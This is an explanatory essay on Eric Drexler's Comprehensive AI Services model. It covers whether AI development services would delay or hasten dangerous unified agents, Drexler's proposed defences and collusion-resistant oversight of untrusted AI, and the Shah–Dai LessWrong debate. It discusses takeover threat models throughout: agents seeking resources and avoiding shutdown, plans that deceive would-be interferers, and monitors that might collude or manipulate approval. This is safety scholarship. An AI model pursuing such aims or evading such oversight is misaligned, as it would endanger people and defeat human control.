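# Automated AI development services as a cheap way to build autonomous agents

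## What AI services and unified agents are, and the objection that joins them

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of how artificial intelligence could come to match or exceed human ability at every kind of task without any single self-directed machine. Eric Drexler, an engineer, developed it at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his model, advanced AI is a growing collection of systems that each do some task for a client, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft. Some of these systems do AI research, so the collection can keep expanding the range of tasks it can do. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, had mostly pictured one very capable agent that improves itself and then acts on the world in pursuit of its goals.

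A translator or a design tool seems much less alarming than an agent of that kind. But if the services can build any AI system on request, they can presumably build the agent too. People disagree about whether the services would then delay dangerous agents or bring them sooner.

*Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report by Drexler (2019), is the main statement of the model. It grew out of Google Docs that he released between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. According to the preface, he wrote it because of a widening gap between theories that equated advanced AI with powerful agents and the AI that developers were producing, in which agency was optional. The report still reads like a set of separate documents. Its sections overlap, and Drexler concedes that he made only a modest effort to harmonise the terminology, so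 the meaning of "agent" may vary between sections.

*The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), the slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico that January, gives a much shorter version of the argument as a chain of questions and answers. AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can gradually take those over, and each improvement in AI then speeds up the next. The chain ends with comprehensive services. The middle step is hard to reject, because anyone who expects AI to automate human work in general has to include the work of AI researchers. It leaves open how long this takes and in what order the tasks are automated.

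### Services, and the services that build them

In Drexler's usage, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another piece of software. An AI service delivers a bounded result, using bounded resources in bounded time.

Drexler's standard example is translation. The system takes a text in one language, produces a text in another, and is then finished. This limits the task but not the system's knowledge. A better translator would know chemistry for chemistry books and a good deal of history and psychology for novels, and Drexler sees no reason why its knowledge should not become superhuman. Drexler (2018), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk with the same title as the later report, described such a translator as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another and said he did not think it was an agent. The system is not rewarded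 for influencing what happens after it produces the text.

In *Comments on CAIS*, a response written after several conversations with Drexler, Richard Ngo (2019) worries that a fuzzy notion of "service" has replaced the fuzzy notion of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like breadth. Ngo points out that if any useful computation counts as a service, so does each lobe of the human brain, and we can't infer anything about a system's safety from calling it a service. The model needs every service to have a specific, known task. Ngo's harder case is an overseer, a service that allocates and combines other services to carry out complicated plans. It would need broad knowledge of the world and might have to follow a plan for a very long time. A ten-year deadline would let us call it bounded, but such a loose limit would provide little of the reassurance that the translator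 does.

Development services are AI services that do AI research and development, and so can build new AI systems on request. Drexler describes the work as interpreting the client's request, asking for clarification, proposing a design, building and testing it, and then monitoring and upgrading the finished system. When he wrote, the available examples were modest programs that searched for better neural-network designs or tuned training settings. Automation has since gone much further. According to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, the leading American laboratories have begun automating large fractions of their research and engineering.

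The distinction between a development service and its product is important to the model. An online translator doesn't need the machinery that designed it, so the developers can leave that machinery out. Development can use far more computing power and time than any single translation would justify. It can also pool experience from many copies of a product, as when the development system for a self-driving car learns from millions of miles of driving a day. Customers can receive a fixed piece of software that the developers have tested. Testing doesn't provide the same assurance for a system that rewrites itself, because the version in use next month may differ from the one tested.

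Development services can also build better development services. Drexler notes that the regress this seems to create is "loopy, not infinite". Some systems produce the next generation of others, so the collection as a whole improves without any individual system having to modify itself. He calls this recursive technology improvement, to distinguish it from the self-improving agent of older theories.

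This ability to make new services justifies the word "comprehensive". However long a fixed catalogue of services is, a client will eventually bring a task it does not cover. A person could learn the new task, but a fixed catalogue has no way to add it, so it falls short of general intelligence however well its services perform. Drexler therefore includes developing new services among the services, so that a request no existing service can meet becomes a request for a new one. This is why he holds that the "C" in CAIS plays the same role as the "G" in AGI.

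Comprehensiveness in this sense is a limit that real services approach. In the 2018 talk, Drexler compared the word to "infinite" and explained that he meant movement in that direction. So at any given time, development services will be good at building some kinds of system and poor at others, and the definition doesn't determine how well they will build general agents.

Because Drexler defines the collection to cover every service, it includes harmful ones. He writes that his model extends to "the service of building unaligned AGI agents", where "unaligned" means that the agents' goals conflict with what people want.

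### Two meanings of "agent"

Section 12.6 of Drexler's report describes the AGI agent he argues against as a single opaque system that modifies itself and pursues, or is apt to pursue, goals in the world. It contains its own means of developing new abilities, so the builder and the product are the same system, which makes it difficult to test. If the services are separate, engineers can examine one component alone, such as the one that predicts human preferences. In an AGI agent, that function would be part of a system that might have an incentive to deceive its examiners.

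Most people use "agent" more loosely, and Drexler often does too. When a questioner at the 2018 talk asked when services become agents, he replied that many services already are agents. He said the word has no sharp definition, but he was inclined to use it for a system that is best thought of as directed toward goals, does some planning, and interacts with the world. A self-driving car is an agent in this sense, and it is also a service, since it takes a passenger to an address and stops.

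Agency in the loose sense is compatible with the services model, and an agent is worrying mostly because of the kind of goal it has. An open-ended goal has no built-in limit of time, resources or scope. The usual example is making as much money as possible. No sum completes the task, and almost any extra resource helps with it, as does avoiding being switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls aims like gaining resources and avoiding being switched off convergent instrumental goals, because agents with very different final goals would have reason to adopt them. Drexler accepts this reasoning for open-ended goals but denies that it applies to bounded tasks. A *unified agent* is a single system with general abilities that pursues open-ended goals in the world. Drexler's AGI agent is an opaque, self-modifying unified agent.

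Developers can also build something that behaves like a unified agent out of services. For example, one service might write plans while a second program carries out the next step of the current plan and reports what happened. When these run in a loop, with a memory to store the reports and a connection to the internet, they form an *assembled agent*. Each part can satisfy the definition of a service, since the planner works for an hour and returns a document, and the second program does one step and halts. But if the owner tells the planner to make as much money as possible and leaves the loop running, the combination has no natural stopping point.

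Drexler does not deny this, and writes in section 6.9 that because services can in principle be fully general, combining them could produce complex agent behaviour, up to and including that of a unitary AGI system. The two kinds of agent still differ in ways that matter for control. In an agent assembled from services, a person can read the plan as it passes from one part to another, and the owner can change the instruction that contains the goal. An opaque agent may have no separate plan to inspect. These advantages depend on somebody using them, and an owner in a hurry could approve every plan without reading it.

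The questions to ask about any particular system are how general its abilities are, whether its goal has limits, and whether people can still see and correct what it does. A good deal of the debate goes wrong by skipping these questions. Some people argue that connecting services together would not produce an AGI agent. That may well be true in Drexler's narrow sense, but it is little comfort if the assembled system can do the same damage. Others conclude that the danger has arrived because people have built some agent from services, but that agent may have a bounded task and rather limited abilities.

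### The objection

With these terms the objection to the model takes only a few lines.

1. Comprehensive development services can build any feasible AI system that a client requests.
2. A unified agent is a feasible AI system.
3. Some client with access to the services will request one.
4. Nothing in the services themselves prevents them from fulfilling the request.
5. Therefore the services will build a unified agent.

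The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The premise about what comprehensive services can build is close to a definition, and disputing it would achieve little, although it describes the limiting case and real services may fall short of it for years. Most participants, including Drexler, assume that unified agents are feasible, though he thinks they would be harder to build than services with the same abilities.

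Whether anyone will want to use AI services to build a unified agent is an empirical question, but one client is enough if they can access sufficiently capable services and pay for them. Drexler himself expects people to want this. He writes in section 12.10 that, given how many people want to realise the dream of AGI, it will probably come about "unless actively prevented".

The fourth premise is compatible with services being bounded by definition, because designing a money-maximising agent is itself a bounded job. The development service receives a specification, uses a fixed amount of computing power, delivers the software and is finished. It can do all this within the limits on its own operation and still deliver an agent that has no limits. Drexler regards the resources that services provide as neutral with respect to their use, and he says in section 29.4 that a world of comprehensive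 services could supply superintelligent agents "absent imposed constraints". Any refusal therefore has to come from constraints that people build into the services or place on the clients.

Drexler himself describes this danger in section 14.4 of the report, part of a section titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks". He writes that comprehensive services necessarily include the development of useful agents with stable and bounded capabilities, but that at a superintelligent level people could also use such services to build general, autonomous, self-modifying systems that match the description of a risky AGI agent. He adds that, without proper direction or constraint, these agents could pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity. A few pages earlier, he grants that services would lower the barriers to AGI and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe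 agents. In section 14.8, he describes people who deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals as a particularly difficult problem, again using the money-maximiser as the example.

Both sides therefore agree that sufficiently advanced services could build a unified agent. Drexler answers that clients would have little reason to want one when services already do the work, and that strong services would by then be available for defence. His critics doubt that the services would arrive long enough before the agent to help.

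### Two meanings of "delay"

"Delay" can mean two different things here. One is when dangerous unified agents arrive, compared with when they would have arrived if nobody had developed the services. The other is the *preparation period*, the time between the arrival of very strong services and the arrival of those agents. A long preparation period would give people time to build defences with the help of the services, but it does not mean that the agents arrive later than they otherwise would have.

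There are two routes to the agent. Some developers may build one directly, without waiting for comprehensive services. Others may wait for the services and then do, or have the services do, whatever work remains. The agent arrives by whichever route is faster. If direct development would succeed in year *D*, the services arrive in year *S*, and the remaining work takes *W* years, then

arrival of agents = the earlier of *D* and *S* + *W*

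preparation period = arrival of agents − *S*

so long as the services come before the agents.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that without services, direct development would produce an agent in year 15. Work on services draws away money and researchers, which delays direct development to year 18, but the services themselves arrive in year 8. When an agent arrives then depends on how much work is left to build one.

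| Work remaining once services exist | Agents arrive | Compared with no services | Preparation period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Year 9 | 6 years sooner | 1 year |
| 5 years | Year 13 | 2 years sooner | 5 years |
| 12 years | Year 18 | 3 years later | 10 years |

In both of the following cases, the same services arrive in year 8. If one year of work then remains, the objection succeeds completely. The agents arrive in year 9, six years earlier than they otherwise would have, and the world has had one year to prepare. If twelve years of work remain, the service route would take until year 20, so direct development produces the agents first, in year 18. That is three years later than they otherwise would have arrived, and the world has had ten years to prepare.

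In the middle row, the agents come two years sooner than they would have without services, but into a world that has had strong services for five years. People who care mainly about the date will consider this a loss, while people who think five years of superhuman help with security is worth more than two extra years without it will consider it a gain, even though both agree on the facts. In this example, services leave the date unchanged if the remaining work takes exactly seven years.

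The arithmetic is greatly simplified. Services will arrive at different times, so *S* is a period rather than a single date, and someone might assemble an early agent before some of the services most useful against it exist. Development services can do much of the work and become faster at it, so *W* is not a fixed amount of human labour. *W* also includes the wait until somebody asks for an agent and any delay caused by restrictions on the services.

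Such restrictions can delay agents only so long. In the example, stretching the remaining work from one year to ten delays the agents by nine years, from year 9 to year 18. Stretching it to twenty years adds no further delay, because the direct developers have finished by year 18. Delaying agents any longer would require restricting those developers too.

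## The view that services make agents less needed and easier to contain

Drexler's argument is a forecast about timing. He expects comprehensive AI services to arrive before anyone builds a unified agent directly. He also expects clients to have little reason to order an agent from those services, which would delay agents further. He thinks people could use that time to build defences that would contain an agent once someone made one. Since 2019 he has become less sure that agents are hard to build, and he has put more weight on the defences.

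### What a buyer would gain from an agent

In section 12 of his report, "AGI agents offer no compelling value", Drexler responds to two reasons people give for thinking such agents unavoidable. Some believe that AI able to improve itself will turn into an agent almost automatically. He replies that development services can improve the technology without any system modifying itself. Others believe that agents would be so valuable that developers could hardly resist building them. He replies that buyers value an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car, caring for a patient, disarming an opponent or writing a symphony. They care how good and reliable the result is, and how much time, money and effort it takes to get. Once services deliver all this, an AGI agent offers the same results with more risk and harder engineering.

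A buyer might still hope that an agent could do something the services could not. Drexler's definition of comprehensive services rules this out, but that matters only to the extent that real services come close to meeting the definition. As long as a new service for an unusual task takes weeks and a lot of money to produce, a general agent that learns the task as it works may well be worth paying for.

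Drexler's most developed example is medical research. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares imagined a superintelligent system tasked with curing cancer and pointed out that nothing in the goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. Drexler replies in section 28 that nobody would sensibly treat curing cancer as a single task. Medical research involves people who develop laboratory techniques, model cells, allocate money, review proposals, treat patients and regulate the results. AI systems could take over the technical and managerial work piece by piece, with human oversight where the law already requires it, such as in experiments on living subjects. The client would get the cure without anyone having to build an agent whose goal is to eliminate cancer.

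In section 27, Drexler accepts that in fast, tactical work such as missile guidance and financial trading, a company or an army that lets AI decide could beat one that waits for a person. He rejects this for strategy, where quality matters more than speed. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options, and a person under time pressure can pick one on instinct. Nor does a fast response require fast planning. American nuclear strategy provides for an immediate counterstrike, though planners have revised it over decades. Drexler also expects senior decision makers to keep their authority, because handing an AI system ever higher decisions would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits unless they were highly confident that its choices would match what people want.

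This argument is persuasive for generals and chief executives, who have staff to advise them and a great deal to lose, but less so for someone with a laptop who wants to make money without supervising the work. That person wants to avoid choosing among options, even excellent ones.

Drexler expects some demand for agents to remain. He writes in section 12.3 that scientific curiosity and long-standing aspirations will encourage people to develop open-ended, self-directed agents, though he considers these motives weaker than military competition, economic competition and the wish to improve human lives. In the report's abstract he also grants that self-modifying agents lose their practical value "even as their implementation becomes more accessible". Services would therefore make agents both less useful and easier to build. A company that only wants the work done would have little reason left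 to build one, but an enthusiast whose whole aim is to have created an AGI would have as much reason as before.

Services can greatly reduce demand for agents without greatly reducing the number built. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100,000 people and organisations have access to sufficiently strong development services. If only one in 10,000 of them orders a unified agent in a given year, that still makes ten agents a year. But if the incentive argument is right, large companies and armies have mostly lost interest, and the remaining clients have less money and computing power. Their agents would be much easier to contain than the product of a national programme.

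### Why services would come first

Drexler argues that comprehensive services would come before AGI agents because the services grow out of ordinary research and development, as researchers automate one step after another with methods they already use. The classic AGI agent was supposed to need conceptual breakthroughs, since its designers would have to discover how to make a machine that improves itself and then how to use it safely.

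In Section 13 of his report, Drexler argues that the agent is the more complicated of the two, although it sounds simpler. An agent that improves itself without limit has to do everything that AI research and development does, including inventing and testing designs. To be generally capable, it also needs the abilities of a comprehensive range of services and a way to coordinate them. Calling all this an agent removes none of the work and, Drexler writes, gives "only the illusion of simplicity". It also creates a further problem for the designer, because a single set of goals has to make the system do every useful task and nothing else.

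Advocates of the agent model usually answer that some future breakthrough will handle the complexity. Drexler says we could then assume the same breakthrough for services. If researchers discover how to make a machine that designs better machines, they can use it in their ordinary development work to build better services.

This establishes that services need not come later than agents, but not that they will come first. Drexler hedges on this point, writing in the heading of Section 29.3 that broad, superintelligent-level services "will (or readily could)" precede agents of that level, and he repeats the hedge elsewhere. Whether services do come first depends on what developers choose to build. A laboratory that made the breakthrough and wanted an agent could build one.

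His concessions are also more exact than summaries of the debate usually suggest. He accepts that services "would lower barriers" to AGI, and so reduce the remaining work. He expects somebody to build it eventually unless others prevent it, but he gives no date. He also grants that clients could obtain superintelligent agents from the services if nobody had restricted them, but he leaves open whether anybody will restrict them.

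Drexler follows each of these concessions with a point about defence. In section 12.10 he writes that AGI may be less threatening in a world that security services have already stabilised, and that superintelligent help with controlling AGI could greatly improve people's position. In section 29.4 he adds that the same services could give strategic advice and provide security. He regards AGI as a possible branch off the path from automated research to comprehensive services, and his case still holds if somebody takes that branch, provided the world is ready by then.

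### Containing an agent in a prepared world

In the older scenarios, a superintelligent agent appears while everyone else has only weak AI. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), calls an ability such as hacking or strategic planning a "superpower" when one agent's ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. Drexler proposes the term "supercapabilities" for abilities that are merely enormous by today's standards. An agent that can break into any computer system of 2019 has a supercapability, but not a superpower if superintelligent services have since rebuilt the world's computer systems.

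The four-step argument in Section 32 of the report starts from the premise that very strong services can exist before AGI agents do. People can then use those services to work towards what Drexler calls defensive stability. Much of present-day security lacks this quality because states protect themselves with weapons that also threaten their neighbours, who arm themselves in reply, a problem strategists call the security dilemma.

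The third step is that people can build the defences unopposed, because no hostile superintelligence exists yet. Drexler expects that civilisation could put enormous resources into the work. He applies Bostrom's convergent instrumental goals to civilisation itself, which also has reason to gather resources and secure its own survival. Finally, defences built with such a head start can constrain the agents that arrive later, whatever their goals, so the argument does not require anyone to have solved the problem of giving an AGI agent good goals.

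He names four defensive measures.

- *Design contests between attackers and defenders.* AI services on a red team look for ways to attack, while those on a blue team design ways to stop them. The contests can run as physical simulations with rules that favour the attackers in kind, while the defenders get a very large advantage in quantity. The aim is to learn under what conditions the defence would win with plenty to spare.
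- *Early deployment.* People build the designs that did well in the contests before any hostile agent exists, and give them more equipment and computing power than they should need. This is a case of what Bostrom calls differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.
- *Surveillance of physical capabilities.* The monitors collect enough information to put a reliable upper limit on the physical harm that an untrustworthy actor could do. They would not necessarily have to understand the actor's software or know its goals.
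- *Physical security measures.* Defenders use the results of the contests to stop threats in time. Drexler says that crude measures might need forceful intervention or tight limits on the physical resources people may hold, and that better designs could presumably be milder.

Drexler says that a thorough search in the design contests would need a good working approximation to "technological completion", at least on paper, meaning rough knowledge of what every feasible technology could do. Services that can supply this knowledge would be among the last to arrive. The services needed to build a fairly dangerous agent could arrive much earlier, and defenders would then be preparing with incomplete designs.

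He discusses hacking only briefly, noting that practical operating systems can already come with mathematically proved security guarantees. His example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, which shows that perfect defence against some kinds of attack is possible. But a hospital or a power company runs a vast amount of other software that has no such proofs, and replacing it would be part of the preparation.

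### Defenders that nobody fully trusts

Superintelligent AI does most of the work in this plan, which raises the question of why the defenders would be any safer than the agents they guard against. Drexler's January 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints his answer from section 20 of the report. He says the computer scientist Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

Drexler argues that people can get trustworthy results from systems they do not individually trust, if the systems cannot successfully collude. Collusion is harder when there are many systems with different training and opposed roles, when they have little opportunity to communicate, interact repeatedly or monitor each other, and when a single defector can ruin the scheme. Developers can create these conditions, and often have ordinary reasons to do so. They already want several systems to propose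 alternatives and several others to find faults. They can also run fixed models that carry no memory from one problem to the next, so one system cannot reciprocate another's earlier help.

Adding critics helps much more when they differ from one another. Suppose 20 critics examine a deceptive plan, and each has a 90 per cent chance of accepting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 accept it is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. If they are copies of one model that reason the same way, the chance stays close to 90 per cent, so the extra 19 critics add almost nothing. Drexler includes diversity among his conditions for this reason, but developers may struggle to create enough of it between models that learn from much the same text.

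In the essay, he also argues that good behaviour by AI systems would not be enough. Even if engineers could guarantee that a superintelligent system would behave well, the people who deploy AI might be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious and "build something nasty". Here he comes close to stating the objection himself, and he concludes that "Stable AI safety requires stable defense."

### What he leaves open

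Drexler calls section 32 an abstract sketch, not a map of a road or a destination. He sets aside what he calls thorny questions about human perceptions, preferences and opportunities. The matters he lists for later work include the security services' policies, how the services would enforce them, what constitutional order would stand behind them, and how different systems of law could coexist. He also leaves open how the interests of powerful, risk-averse actors could align well enough to get the defences built.

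This last gap affects the claim that preparation is unopposed, because governments can object to the preparations even though a hostile AGI agent can't do so before it exists. Drexler wants the defensive systems to be impartial and to have very large advantages in intelligence gathering, planning and equipment over anyone they might have to stop. A state that did not control these systems, or did not believe they were impartial, could see them as a threat and try to prevent their deployment. Drexler makes a similar point in section 32.7, where he argues against letting one well-intentioned superintelligent agent run the world because an attempt to take control would provoke pre-emptive opposition from powerful actors. His own proposal is less ambitious, since it aims at physical security and leaves people to pursue their different values, but its early stages might look similar to an outsider.

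In sections 31 and 34, he also considers the possibility that progress becomes so fast that one group opens a wide lead, perhaps because it keeps its development tools to itself. That group could then have something like the superpowers that a prepared world is supposed to rule out. The plan works best if strong services are widely available to defenders, but wide availability also gives more people the chance to have them build an agent.

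### What language models changed

In 2023 Drexler reassessed his report in light of large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The report had appeared a month before OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. He thought his abstract picture still fitted quite well, but admitted that the technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single general model could now translate, summarise, write code or answer medical questions.

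He altered two of his arguments. He still knew of no persuasive case for powerful unitary agents, and attributed their appeal to inertia, a convenient habit of picturing AI as a person, and bragging rights. But he now wrote that general agents may be reachable more directly than he had thought, and that their development seemed likely even though services had reduced their value. He also accepted that language models suggest how one system can contain very broad abilities. He judged that this weakened the complexity argument significantly but not decisively.

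Both changes shorten the preparation period. If one model already has broad abilities, direct developers need fewer breakthroughs, and a client of the services has less to assemble. Drexler was also concerned about the roles these models can take on. Depending on the prompt, a model with no goals of its own can act as a system that pursues bounded goals or as one that plans world conquest. He expected the main danger to come from people who are irresponsible, seek power or act out of malice.

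His revisions did not cover the sections on defence, so the four steps remained as he wrote them in 2019. Those steps begin with strong services existing before agents, although he had just given reasons to expect a smaller gap between the two.

Drexler did find a way to keep the structure of the model. In an essay on what he calls the open agency model, he explains that the architecture describes roles and the relationships between them, and that large, highly capable models could fill any or all of the roles. The same model might write a plan in one session and criticise it in another, without either session controlling the whole project. He thinks that for large undertakings such as building a factory, merging planning, decisions, execution and auditing into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks and simplify nothing. This is a reasonable reply for projects of that size. But engineers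 in 2019 would have needed the separation to make the system work at all, whereas it is now optional and a careless operator can leave it out.

### Agency as an option, and the turn to defence

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, gives another reason to expect services rather than agents. In biological evolution, organisms that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so the urge to survive underlies everything else animals do. Developers select AI models for doing tasks well, and the training objective does not include the model's own survival. Drexler compares this process to breeding dogs and cattle. He concludes that AI systems by default have "responsive agency", meaning they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or role.

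Drexler distinguishes the foundational drives of animals from what he calls contingent agency, which arises from particular conditions and design choices. For example, language models can imitate the goal-directed people in their training text, and economic pressure can favour systems that pursue goals persistently. He also says that people could deliberately design an AI system with foundational drives. His argument is therefore a good answer to the fear that any sufficiently intelligent machine will want to take over, but it doesn't answer the objection about development services, in which a client asks for an agent with an open-ended goal. His only reply to that client is that building "an AGI" seems "useless, or worse", which repeats the incentive argument.

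Drexler sets out his present position most fully in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay that condenses 27 earlier articles. Anthropic's model Claude summarised the core ideas while Drexler steered and edited. *My agents are working. Are yours?* (Clark, 2026), the 19 January issue of a newsletter on AI research, presented the essay as newly published. Clark, who works at Anthropic, found much of the argument sensible, reasoning that people will have more say over powerful AI if they have already built institutions that can direct it.

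In the essay, Drexler describes AI as "a pool of resources, not a creature". He accepts that developers may build unified entities, but argues that large projects don't need them. Human institutions have reached the Moon without anyone controlling or understanding the whole project. This works because some people draw up plans, others choose between them, and others carry out limited parts of the work on a budget while auditors watch. AI systems could do most of these jobs, with people making the choices. Since finishing an assignment on time and within budget is a bounded goal, he sees no reason for the systems that do the work to seek power.

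He then turns to why rival powers might cooperate on defence, a question he had left open in 2019. If advanced AI could multiply the world's resources a thousandfold, he argues, the difference between getting 50 per cent and 90 per cent of them would matter much less than making sure the expansion happens. The claim assumes logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to its owner.

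For example, suppose a power holds half of today's resources. If it shares the expansion equally with its rival, its wealth grows by a factor of 1,000, and its gain in utility is the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9. If it fights and ends up with 90 per cent, its wealth grows by a factor of 1,800, for a gain of about 7.5. Suppose also that losing the fight would leave its wealth unchanged, for a gain of zero. Fighting is then the better choice only if the power is more than 92 per cent sure of winning, since 6.9 divided by 7.5 is about 0.92. Drexler thinks nobody can be that confident about an AI race, because too much will remain unknown about rivals' secret progress and the outcome of a conflict between AI systems.

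This argument depends heavily on its assumption about utility. A leader who cares more about being ahead of a rival than about being rich will find 90 per cent more than slightly better than 50. Drexler also accepts that abundance does not settle the question of security, and for this he relies on verification and defence. He had discussed both in *AI Prospects*, the series that the essay condenses, covering structured transparency in July 2024 and a national pivot to defence that December. Structured transparency reveals particular facts to the other side while protecting other secrets, using tools such as automatic redaction and limits on what an inspector can ask. It would let rivals check that new systems are defensive, and AI could then help to deploy such systems quickly and at scale.

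He does not expect governments to agree to this now. He proposes that analysts prepare the plans while official competition continues, so that leaders have an alternative ready when the present policy breaks down. The *Framework* essay calls this a late pivot to defence. The delay makes the plan politically more realistic but uses up part of the preparation period, because the main deployment work would start only after leaders had changed their minds.

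These later essays still contain little about the client who wants an agent anyway. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide by a sympathetic reader who has followed his work for more than ten years, explains that Drexler does not consider agents impossible and argues only that AI can transform the world without them. The guide lists important questions that he mostly leaves alone, including when people would want agents even if they had plenty of powerful non-agentic systems. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the guide, a participant in the 2019 discussion complained that Drexler had also ignored such questions when others raised them. The guide's author suggested that Drexler may not think answering them is what he does best.

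### What has to be true for the view to hold

Services make the world safer from unified agents only if very few of the people who can use strong development services want such an agent, or if defences are ready before the agents are. For the second condition to hold, if defences take *T* years to build and deploy after the services arrive, the preparation period in the earlier arithmetic has to be at least *T* years.

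Low demand can satisfy the first condition for a time, and it helps with the second because people can prepare while there is no willing client. By Drexler's own account, low demand can't last indefinitely, since he expects somebody to build AGI unless others actively prevent it. So in the long run his case depends on the defences, and on people starting to build them early enough.

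## The view that services bring dangerous agents sooner

Drexler's plan for defence depends on a period when strong services exist but dangerous agents do not. In January 2019 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, posted a summary of Drexler's report on the forum LessWrong. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had seen the report in draft, asked in the comments why there would be such a period. He asked why someone wouldn't combine services into an agent, or use services to design one, as soon as they could.

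If somebody uses the services to build agents, superintelligent agents arrive at nearly the same time as superintelligent services. In the earlier arithmetic, the remaining work *W* and the preparation period both shrink almost to nothing. The agents also arrive sooner than direct developers would have managed without help. The plan needs strong services to come years before agents, but Dai noted that section 32 of the report, which describes the defences, argues only that they *can* come first.

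Shah said he had read the report three or four times because he had a lot of trouble understanding it. He answered for Drexler as well as he could and said where he disagreed.

### A reason to hurry

Shah first answered that nobody would need the agent, since services could do any task it could. He added that he did not believe this himself, because unified agents seem to work better. Dai replied that if an agent built quickly could take over the world before the defences were ready, that alone would be reason enough for some people to build one.

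Drexler's incentive argument concerns buyers who want a cure or a car, and it barely applies to a buyer who wants power. Working defences would discourage that buyer, but the plan to build them may be a reason to hurry. If governments announce that five years from now no agent will be able to seize control, anyone hoping to seize control learns that they have less than five years to do it.

Shah suspected Drexler would deny that the agent could take over, since it would not be much more capable than the services everyone else had. People might try to take over with services alone, but Shah thought Drexler was arguing only against accidents with agents, not against malicious use. Dai found this reading hard to reconcile with the report. If agents were no more capable than services, Drexler could have said that police and armies equipped with services would deal with an agent as they would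 with a human attacker. Instead he wrote a long section on special preparations. Shah replied that the early sections contain Drexler's core model, while the later ones often answer particular critics. Shah himself was among those who kept telling Drexler that agents would outperform services.

Shah may well be right about how the report came to be written, but equal capability protects people only after they use it. A hospital whose software has many security flaws is still vulnerable even if a service that could rewrite all of it went on sale last week.

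### A plan maker, a plan executor and the internet

Dai asked which parts of the report argued that agents would come later than services, and Shah listed several, including those on automated research, specialisation and the hidden complexity of agents. Dai read them as showing only that agents won't come earlier than services. He found only one passage that went further, in section 13.5, where Drexler says that the abilities of an AGI agent must not only exist but also be integrated into a single self-modifying system. Dai asked why integration should add much work. He argued that someone could connect a plan maker to a plan executor, and connect that to the internet so that it could call on other services as needed.

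Dai's machine is an assembled agent. Shah replied that Drexler would not call it an AGI agent. Shah took Drexler to mean a system that developers train end to end, adjusting all its parts together to improve the final result, until the system uses all its intelligence to pursue one long-term goal. Dai's machine is not trained this way. Its parts come from different places, and its goal depends on what the owner asks the plan maker for.

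Shah thought this mattered because people can check the plan as it passes between the parts, for example with a model that predicts whether they would approve of it. Shah argued that an opaque agent would be harder to supervise, because an approval model strong enough to supervise it would have to be another agent of the same kind, with a goal such as predicting approval as accurately as possible. That model could then manipulate people to make their approval easier to predict. A prediction service that does not search for ways to influence people would not have this problem.

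He conceded that the distinction "does not clearly solve any major problem". It gives a careful owner a better chance of catching a bad plan, which helps prevent accidents. But Dai had asked how much work it would take to get from the services to the agent, and the reply supports Dai's argument, since an agent that needs no joint training should be quicker to make.

Dai had also assumed a careless owner. His example was a request for a plan to cure cancer. The planning service is bounded, but Dai thought its plan could still describe a course of action that would wipe out humanity, including steps for deceiving anyone who might interfere. A person who read the plan could reject it, but someone who wanted an agent as quickly as possible might remove whatever made the plans suitable for human readers and have the planner write directly for a machine.

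Shah accepted the correction. Aims such as gaining resources and avoiding interference would then be "one level up", as he put it, in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it. He expected them to be easier to deal with there. A client can ask for a plan that interprets the request pragmatically rather than literally, and people can find a bad step more easily in a plan than inside a neural network. He thought these precautions might become standard practice if they are easy enough. That would protect against most clients, who have no wish to cause a disaster, but not against the one in Dai's example, who has removed the precautions on purpose.

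Another participant, Peter McCluskey, objected that Drexler would never give software a goal as broad as curing cancer. After rereading section 27, he instead thought Drexler expected senior decision makers to have planning services capable of producing dangerously broad plans, and to restrict other people's access to those services. On this reading, safety depends much more on who can use the planning services than on the services being bounded. It also requires fairly responsible organisations to develop strong services well before anyone else develops something equally powerful. McCluskey considered that plausible, but called it one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis.

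He also wondered whether ordinary people could assemble an agent from publicly sold services. A self-driving car, Google Translate, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover did not sound to him like a dangerous combination. He admitted that he had looked for risks for a few minutes and found none, and that he would prefer a more convincing argument. His list also leaves out a general planner, which Dai's machine depends on.

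### Planning years ahead

Shah gave one positive reason to expect agents later than services. He observed that all existing techniques for building AI produced systems that optimise over a limited period. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns by trial and error from a reward, and developers usually divide its practice into episodes, such as single games of Go. Events after a game ends don't affect the reward, so training doesn't encourage the system to plan for them.

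Developers can't easily make the episodes longer, because longer episodes delay the results. Suppose a system needs a million practice runs. If each run takes an hour, 10,000 copies working in parallel can finish them in about four days. If each run is instead a ten-year plan for a company, the developers have to wait ten years for the first results, however many copies they use, and another ten to test the first improvement. They could avoid the wait with a simulator, but it would have to model ten years of the world roughly correctly.

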